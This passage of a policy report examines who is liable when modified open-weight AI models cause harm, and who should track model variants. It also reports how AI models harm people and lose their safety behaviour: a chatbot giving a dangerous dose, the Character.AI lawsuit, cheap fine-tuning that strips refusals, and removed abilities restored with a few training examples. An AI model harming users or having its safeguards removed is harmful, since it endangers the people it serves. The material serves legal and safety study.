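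| Redistributor | None on the same conditions; a commercial one could be liable as a distributor, or as a manufacturer if compression was a substantial modification | Possible if it ignored reports of dangerous answers |
| Application company | Liable for the whole product, including free components | Possible if it tested carelessly |
| Clinic | Usually none, unless it modified the application substantially or offered it under its own name | Possible if it relied on the application carelessly |

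The patient's easiest claim is against the application company. She needs her medical records, the conversation, and an expert's opinion that the dose was dangerous and caused the bleeding. She can ask the court to order the company to disclose its logs, test results and system prompt. She does not have to prove which change to the model produced the answer, because the company is responsible for the whole product.

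If the clinic's staff should have noticed the bad advice, the clinic may be liable too. The company still owes the patient the full €300,000, because another party's mistake does not reduce the company's liability to her. Her own mistake could reduce it, for example if she ignored a pharmacist who told her not to take the painkiller.

### Tracing the fault through the chain

The defendants may still argue over who should ultimately bear the loss. Hacker and Holweg propose running the same tests on the original model and the variant. If only the variant produces the harmful output, the modifier would be responsible. If the original also produces it at a statistically significant rate, its provider would be responsible too, and both may be liable if each contributed.

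Suppose an expert puts 1,000 questions about medicines to each version and counts the dangerous answers:

| Version | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2 |
| Hobbyist's variant | 70 |
| Compressed copy | 72 |
| Finished application | 80 |

The jump from 2 to 70 is far too large to be due to chance. The later increases of 2 and 8 are smaller than the standard error of about 12, so the test gives no good evidence that compression or the application's prompt made the model more dangerous.

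If b is the original model's rate of dangerous answers and v is the finished product's, the share that would not have occurred without the changes is roughly

share = (v − b) / v

The share of dangerous answers attributable to the modification is (80 − 2)/80, or 97.5%. If the original model had given 50 dangerous answers, the share would be only 37.5%, and most of the danger would have been there from the start. This is evidence about averages, so it can't show for certain what caused one patient's answer. An expert should therefore also repeat the patient's exact question many times on each version.

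In this example, the hobbyist caused most of the danger but is probably outside the Directive. The application company could sue the hobbyist for negligence under national law, but it chose to build an untested free model into a medical product, and the hobbyist may not have €300,000.

### Unknown lineage and anonymous modifiers

If nobody knows where the model came from, the patient's claim against the application company hardly changes. The company is worse off, because it cannot run the comparison or identify anyone to share the cost. It could try to identify the original from the weights, but no such method can prove who trained the variant.

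The patient's position is much worse if the application company is bankrupt. She would then have to prove that the clinic was careless, or find a commercial supplier further up the chain. A distributor is liable if she asks it to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, and it fails to do so within a month. Online marketplaces have a similar duty if an ordinary consumer would think they supplied the product or controlled the seller. A hub that only hosts free files would rarely meet that condition.

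The hub may have the email address behind an anonymous account. But the Directive's disclosure rule applies only to the parties in the case, so national law determines whether a hub that is not a defendant must hand over the address. If the anonymous modifier acted commercially, the three-year period for suing does not start until the patient knows, or should know, who the modifier is. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product was placed on the market, even if she has not identified the modifier by then.

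Someone who downloads the hobbyist's variant and runs it at home has even less protection. They have no application company to sue, and the original developer is strictly liable only if its own model was defective and it supplied the model commercially. The Directive lets countries use compensation schemes when no liable party can pay, but does not require them to create any.

### Harms outside the Directive

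National fault law covers many harms that the Directive leaves out, such as defamation. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act after learning of them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply similar reasoning to language models, including customized ones. A modifier would then need a way to receive complaints and block harmful answers.

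A breach of the AI Act may also support a claim for damages in countries such as Germany, where people can sue over violations of laws meant to protect them. But the claimant normally has to prove fault without the Directive's presumptions. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such claims easier, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Modified products in American law

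The United States has no general federal product liability law, and the rules differ between states. Claimants usually allege both negligence and strict liability for a defective design or missing warnings. Many states have limited joint and several liability, so claimants may be unable to recover a bankrupt defendant's share.

American courts have only begun to decide whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following long conversations with Character.AI chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge also allowed her to proceed with a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app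 was defective. Adam Raine's parents brought similar claims against OpenAI in August 2025 after their son's suicide.

Both cases concern companies' own chatbots, but older cases about machines show how courts might treat modified models. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a worker injured his hand in a moulding machine after his employer had cut a hole in its safety gate. Despite evidence that the manufacturer knew about such changes, New York's highest court ruled that the manufacturer was not liable for a design defect, because the machine had been safe when sold.

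The same court limited this defence in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A supermarket had removed the guard from a meat grinder, and a teenage worker lost his hand. The court ruled that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of the dangers of a foreseeable modification, even if the modification defeats a design-defect claim. Ohio's approach can be stricter. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 case, *Welch Sand & Gravel v. O & K Trojan*, in which the court stated that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can itself be a defect.

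An open-weight developer could argue that its model was reasonably safe when released and that someone else's fine-tuning made it dangerous. The claimant could reply that fine-tuning is foreseeable and is one of the main reasons for publishing weights. The developer's best protection might be a clear warning that even harmless training can weaken refusals, with advice to repeat the safety tests. But a patient will never see a warning on a model page, and the application company may not see it either if the redistributor leaves it out.

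Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Courts applying such a rule to a variant would have to decide who its developer is and whose intentions count. The original company might have to pay for harm caused by changes it never saw, but if the modifier counts as the developer instead, the claimant may have to sue an anonymous hobbyist. Applying the rule is also difficult when someone trained the variant to cause harm, because the modifier intended its actions even though the original developer did not.

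### Contracts and insurance

Licences, usage policies and contracts can move a loss from one company to another. The Apache 2.0 licence, for example, provides software "as is" and disclaims liability as far as the law allows. Meta's Llama licence also requires users to indemnify Meta against third parties' claims that arise from their use or distribution of the model. If a usage policy forbids medical advice, the developer would have a claim against a company that ignored the ban, and the policy would help show that the developer did not intend that use.

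The patient has not agreed to any of these terms. Under the Directive, no contract can limit or exclude a company's liability to an injured person, even if that person signed it. If the application company's contract caps its liability to the clinic at €50,000, the patient can still claim €300,000 from the company. The cap affects only how the two businesses divide the cost. An indemnity is also worth no more than the assets of whoever gave it, and one from an anonymous hobbyist is worth almost nothing.

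Under the Directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to seek recourse from that company if the software proves defective. The draft laws in Germany and Slovakia left this rule out, according to Inside Privacy, and Germany explained that ordinary contract law already allows such agreements. A small firm that sells fine-tuned models could therefore protect itself from recourse claims by its business customers, but an injured patient could still sue it directly.

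Insurance provides money that a small modifier or application company would not otherwise have. Jones Day reports that insurers are already factoring the new European rules into premiums and tightening their conditions. In Germany, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) warns of gaps in businesses' existing cover and urges brokers to check their clients' policies. In the United States, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a company's general liability insurance may not cover its chatbot.

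Insurers could also require better records. An application company that can name its model's parent, show test results for the variant and produce a log of prompt changes is easier to insure than one that downloaded an unlabelled file. Open-weight developers are difficult to insure because an insurer cannot count the variants of their models or find out what people use them for.

### Should the original developer pay?

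Supporters of holding the original developer liable argue that it usually has the most money and expertise. Before release, it can test how easily others can remove its safeguards, and improving the original model may benefit thousands of later variants. It also decides whether to publish the weights. If modifiers and small sellers cannot pay for the harm they cause, the developer gains from wide use of its model while injured people bear part of the cost.

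Others would place liability on whoever controlled the change. The modifier chose the training data, and the application company chose the use. They can also test the variant, which the developer may not know exists. If developers had to pay for harm caused by every later change, modifiers would have less reason to be careful, and developers might stop publishing weights. Smaller developers would probably stop first, because they could least afford unlimited liability.

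European politicians are divided over how much more liability AI companies should face. Socialists and Greens called for new AI liability rules in an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the maker of an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The charger comparison fits a model that was dangerous when its developer released it better than one that someone else has retrained.

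The Directive's focus on the company that sells the finished product seems sensible for ordinary injuries, because the patient has an identifiable defendant and that company can test the product in the setting where people will use it. The original developer remains liable for defects that it supplied commercially. The arrangement works less well when the harm is larger than the seller can pay for. If a company with €1 million in assets and no insurance causes €10 million of harm, the injured people will be left at least €9 million short. Compulsory insurance for high-risk applications could cover such losses without making the original developer pay for changes it did not control, if insurers are willing to sell it.

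## Proposals for who should keep track of variants

People can claim damages only after they have been injured, and the claim may fail if nobody can identify who modified the model. Several researchers want governments to decide in advance who must track and check variants. They disagree about how much of this work should be done by the original developer, by modifiers and by the platforms that distribute the files.

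### Duties for modifiers or for original developers

Williams and colleagues compare three options. The first is to regulate downstream modifiers directly. Their duties could range from light ones, such as registering with an authority or updating the original model's documentation, to heavy ones, such as producing a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a model is safe enough for a given use. A regulator could then act against a dangerous variant without waiting for the upstream developer. But it would have to supervise thousands of companies and individuals. Some could not afford to comply, and others would ignore the rules because they expected no inspection.

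The second option is to make upstream developers limit the risks of modification. A company that hosts its own model could check customers' identities, monitor fine-tuning and forbid certain changes. Any developer could also test modified copies before release and leave a safety margin for improvements that others might make. Under the third option, governments would add no new duties but would publish guidance and clarify how liability law applies to modifiers. Guidance is quick to produce and lets a government try out requirements before imposing them, but modifiers can ignore it.

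Williams and colleagues recommend guidance as a minimum and expect duties on upstream developers to be necessary. These developers are few and usually have the money and expertise to fulfil them. Many say they already monitor customers or test modified versions, so a rule would mainly extend existing practice to the rest. A law that ignored modification would also be easy to defeat, since a modifier could remove the safeguards it required.

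Upstream duties have drawbacks too. A company could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Cautious developers might ban useful changes or store customers' conversations for long periods. Most of the measures are also impractical for open-weight models.

Williams and colleagues outline a narrow duty for some modifiers. Governments would introduce it only if modified models caused enough harm despite the other measures. It would apply to anyone who modifies an already regulated model and either knowingly weakens its safeguards significantly or has another reason to expect unacceptable risk, such as a warning from the upstream developer. These modifiers would have to register, describe their changes and intended use, and show that the risk is acceptable or that they have contained it.

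Unlike the Commission's one-third threshold, this test would cover someone who spends a few dollars to remove a regulated model's refusals. But if the law regulated only models above 10^25 FLOP, every variant of a typical 8-billion-parameter model would be exempt. A company that weakened a model's refusals by accident and never noticed might also be exempt. Waiting for evidence of harm is also risky, because news reports rarely establish whether someone had modified the model involved. Williams and colleagues want governments to investigate this question themselves.

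### Can developers publish weights that resist change?

Upstream duties would work better for open-weight models if developers could make the weights hard to repurpose. Developers could try deleting a dangerous ability before release, so that removing the model's refusals would expose little of it. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested this for the AI company Reflection. To succeed, a method had to remove the chosen ability, withstand later tampering, and leave neighbouring abilities intact. None of the methods they tested met all three requirements.

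The researchers used harmless abilities as stand-ins for dangerous ones. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to refuse 159 geography questions, and it refused them all. When they gave it a list of possible answers that included the right one, it still chose correctly 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the original model. But the smaller model that wrote the lists guessed about as well on its own, which weakens the evidence that Qwen3-8B kept the knowledge.

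The results for programming were clearer. Proud and Fram tried to remove the ability to write Perl, a programming language, without harming Python or Bash. Editing a single layer achieved this in all five runs, but each edited model regained at least half of its lost performance after training on eight examples. Editing more layers rarely removed Perl cleanly. In one run that edited every layer, the share of Perl problems solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no room to stop at the right point. Other such runs damaged Bash before they removed enough Perl.

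The experiments covered models with 67 million to 8 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. Proud and Fram conclude that deletion after training is not enough by itself to justify releasing a dangerous model. They next plan to test training methods that confine a sensitive subject to removable parts of the model from the start. Even a successful method would only make an ability harder to restore, because someone with enough computing power can train a model from scratch.

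Proud and Fram believe that open-weight models are not yet capable enough for such removal to be critical. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing models in use, cites arguments that these models are approaching the capabilities of the best hosted ones, so there may be little time to develop better methods. Until better methods exist, an upstream developer has most of its influence before release.

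### How weak rules for modifiers can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that regulating only the companies that adapt AI models can make products less safe. A government might prefer this approach if upstream developers have so little control over their models after others adapt them. A version of the paper appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026.

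Their simplest model has one upstream developer and one specialist that adapts its technology. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for either company or both, and the companies agree how to split the revenue. The developer then brings the technology to safety level s₀, and the specialist raises it to s₁. If the developer's share of the revenue is δ, the profits are

developer: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

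specialist: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ set the two companies' costs. The table assumes an equal split and sets the other three constants to 1, as the paper does in its examples.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's level, s₀ | Final level, s₁ | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
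| 0.40 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.60 for the specialist | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 for the developer, 1.00 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With a minimum of 0.40, the developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist must reach 0.40 anyway and can still make a small profit. The final product is then less safe than it would be without a rule. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect, while lower ones change nothing. A minimum of 0.60 improves safety but leaves the specialist with no profit. When both companies face suitable minimums, safety doubles and both earn more because each can rely on the other to contribute.

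Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak safety minimum backfires however the companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A minimum is weak if it is below the safety level the companies would have reached without regulation. The proof assumes that costs rise with the square of effort, that customers pay for safety, and that the regulator enforces the minimum perfectly. Fewer weak minimums backfire if customers pay much more for performance than for safety.

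The model also assumes that the specialist can only add safety, so it leaves out modifiers who weaken an AI model's refusals. Qi and Nikkumbh found that fine-tuning often reduces safety. Laufer himself writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The model is a good reason not to relieve upstream developers of their duties when regulating modifiers. It has less bearing on record-keeping duties, which set no minimum level of safety.

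### Shared duties and a test of consequences

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends separate governance for modifiers, hosts and deployers, because a developer's internal controls do not carry over when others use the weights. It does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes. Hacker and Holweg propose a more specific division of the work, which they call federated compliance. The upstream developer tests and documents the original model, the modifier repeats the tests on the variant, and the two share enough information to explain any differences.

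A modifier's duties would depend on the kind of change. Hacker and Holweg usually treat system prompts, custom GPTs and retrieval as minor changes, and distillation as creating a new model. For fine-tuning, they combine the one-third computing threshold with a consequence scan, a structured review of what could go wrong and whom it would affect. A change is substantial if it exceeds the threshold or the scan reveals a major new risk.

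At present, a modifier has either all the duties of a model provider or none of them. Hacker and Holweg propose two levels in between. Track A, for substantial changes, requires a risk evaluation before release, in proportion to the change. Track B, for minor ones, requires only the scan and documentation, and the modifier remains liable for harm. Applied to a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the test gives these results:

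| Fine-tuning run | Computing compared with the threshold | Likely result of the scan | Track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens of ordinary machinery manuals | 1/500,000 | No major new risk | B |
| 10 million tokens of hate speech | 1/500,000 | Major new risk | A |
| 6 trillion tokens of legal texts | 1.2 times | Not needed to reach the threshold | A, unless extensive evidence shows that the change is minor |

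A test based only on the amount of computing used would treat the two small runs alike. The large run costs about $600,000, so whoever modifies a model this way can probably afford a careful evaluation.

The scan depends on someone recognising the danger beforehand. The 1,800 harmless examples that weakened Tiny Aya's refusals in Korean would probably have passed it, and Track B would not have required the test that revealed the problem. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that small runs can have unexpected effects, citing emergent misalignment. Track B could also require a basic comparison of the original and the variant, which takes little work apart from the human reading.

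Modifiers would also judge their own changes, and they have a reason to find nothing. Small companies could follow a lighter procedure with templates and an established code of conduct, but their liability would stay the same, which gives them some incentive to take the scan seriously.

### Platforms and redistributors

A regulator could reach many variants through a few hubs and redistributors, since three accounts made over half of the compressed uncensored models that 10a Labs found. Hacker and Holweg would give AI hosting services duties like those the EU's Digital Services Act places on online platforms. These could include moderating content, publishing reports on it, and providing a way to report harm.

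Moderating models is difficult because, as Gorwa and Veale (2023) point out, a model can both contain content and serve as an open-ended tool. A moderator can decide whether a photograph breaks the rules by looking at it, but has to run a model to find out what it does, and the same model may have both lawful and unlawful uses.

Removing a model from one platform can also lead people to upload it to another. In May 2025, Civitai changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that people were re-uploading such models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model" that hid whom they depicted. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, researchers at the University of Zurich, had a list of the deleted models with their hashes. A hub can use such a list to recognise an unaltered file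 even if it has been renamed.

*Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, recommends that hubs share these hashes, track mirrored copies and tell one another about removals. This would stop the simplest re-uploads. But saving the weights in another format changes the hash, so hubs would also need to compare the weights directly.

Platforms have more control when they run a model as well as storing it. Hugging Face's Spaces are demonstrations that anyone can use in a browser. For AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), researchers created their own Spaces to see what people asked for. Of the requests they monitored, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were to undress or otherwise sexualize a person. In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, 3% showed evidence of checking their output. None checked the prompts or images users submitted, according to a letter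 to Hugging Face's chief executive that the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress published in July. Hugging Face's policy forbids intimate images made without consent.

The case for duties is strong here, because whoever runs a Space can check a request before the model processes it. Checking every stored file would affect many more lawful users. AI Forensics notes that universities, companies and individual researchers use the same platform. One of the largest redistributors of uncensored models also republishes other models, so closing its account would remove about 70 of those for each of its models in the 10a Labs dataset.

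Platforms could instead require redistributors to keep the original model's record attached to each copy and to act on removal notices. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that platforms should automatically pass on safety information when someone fine-tunes or republishes a model. A redistributor who makes thousands of copies would then not have to fill in each record by hand.

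Such a feature may also work better than a formal rule. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang (2026) found that community norms shaped individual model creators' sense of responsibility more than formal policies did. The creators used responsible-AI tools mainly to protect themselves and gain visibility. They would therefore probably cooperate more with a parent label that also credits them than with one that serves only the regulator.

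### What a registry would record

Two kinds of registry would help investigators. One would keep reference copies of original models, so that investigators could check whether a variant's fault is also in the original. The other would list modified models and what their makers changed. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary registry of each kind. Williams and colleagues would make registration compulsory for their narrow group of modifiers.

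The reference copies would be most useful for hosted models, because outsiders may lose all access to a hosted model when its provider retires it, as OpenAI plans to do with GPT-4o in January 2027. An open-weight original usually remains available somewhere. Hacker and Holweg would use liability rules to encourage developers to deposit copies. If a developer had not deposited one, a court would presume that its original was at fault until the developer showed otherwise, either with verifiable documentation or by presenting evidence in confidence to a neutral third party. This presumption would need new legislation.

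Tinker charges ten cents per gigabyte per month for storage. At that rate, storing an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits would cost $1.60 a month, and storing Kimi K3.1 Pro at one byte per parameter would cost $280. Security could cost far more, since a repository holding several companies' unpublished weights would be an obvious target for thieves.

The amount of work a registry of variants would require depends on what triggers an entry. Hugging Face gains about 2,500 models a day, including originals. If each needed an entry that took an official 15 minutes to check, every day's additions would occupy 78 people for eight hours. Registering only variants of very capable models whose makers knowingly weakened the safeguards would take far less work, but the authority would depend on those makers to come forward. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight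 Foundation Models* suggests scaling duties with the amount of computing used in training, test performance or the extent of a model's use. Scaling them with use would let a hobbyist publish freely until many people adopted the model.

Software could check part of each entry. Comparing an open-weight variant with its declared parent would cost a few cents at the rates Ritch estimated. The comparison would not confirm the training data or the intended use, which an authority would have to take on trust or investigate.

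Filling in the form could cost a small publisher more than the training. Two hours of paperwork at $50 an hour comes to $100, more than 20 times the $4.40 price of the run on Tinker. If the training program filled in the parent model's hash and the settings, the publisher would need only a few minutes to describe the purpose. Requiring safety tests would add several hours of reading for each language.

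A dishonest modifier might not register. A compulsory registry could still help, because an authority can more easily prove that a variant is unregistered than that it caused an injury. But the authority would first have to identify the modifier, who may be anonymous or in another country.

### The case against tracking duties

Defenders of open release fear that such duties would discourage people from sharing models. Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, makes this argument against holding original developers responsible for what others do with their models. In *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality* (2024), she compares a developer to an artist who would have to pay for any harm caused by works derived from the original. Few artists would then release their work. She also compares the developer to a carmaker required to prevent every criminal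 use of its cars.

Howell argues that under rules like these, a developer could never let a model out of its direct control. Only closed communities would have access, which may be why some AI companies do not mind more regulation. Open-source developers also build on one another's work and cannot control everything that goes into their models or comes from them.

This argument is strong against unlimited liability for upstream developers but weaker against record-keeping. Authors can usually decide who may adapt their work, and countries register cars without making the manufacturer liable for every crime committed with one. Requiring a modifier to name the parent model does not make the parent's developer responsible for the variant.

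Hugging Face's *2024 NTIA Response* (2024), written for a US government inquiry into open weights, asks regulators to distinguish the risks of the technology from those of the release method. A fraudster can also write phishing messages with a hosted model, and a special duty for open-weight models would not cover that use. But the release method affects tracking, because only a hosted variant stays under its provider's control.

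Record-keeping also has drawbacks. Williams and colleagues warn that regulation often burdens small companies more than large ones and can increase market concentration. A compulsory register would also take away the anonymity of hobbyists who have done nothing wrong, and some would stop publishing. A pseudonymous account that the platform can contact would preserve most of that anonymity and still let someone warn the modifier about a fault in the parent model.
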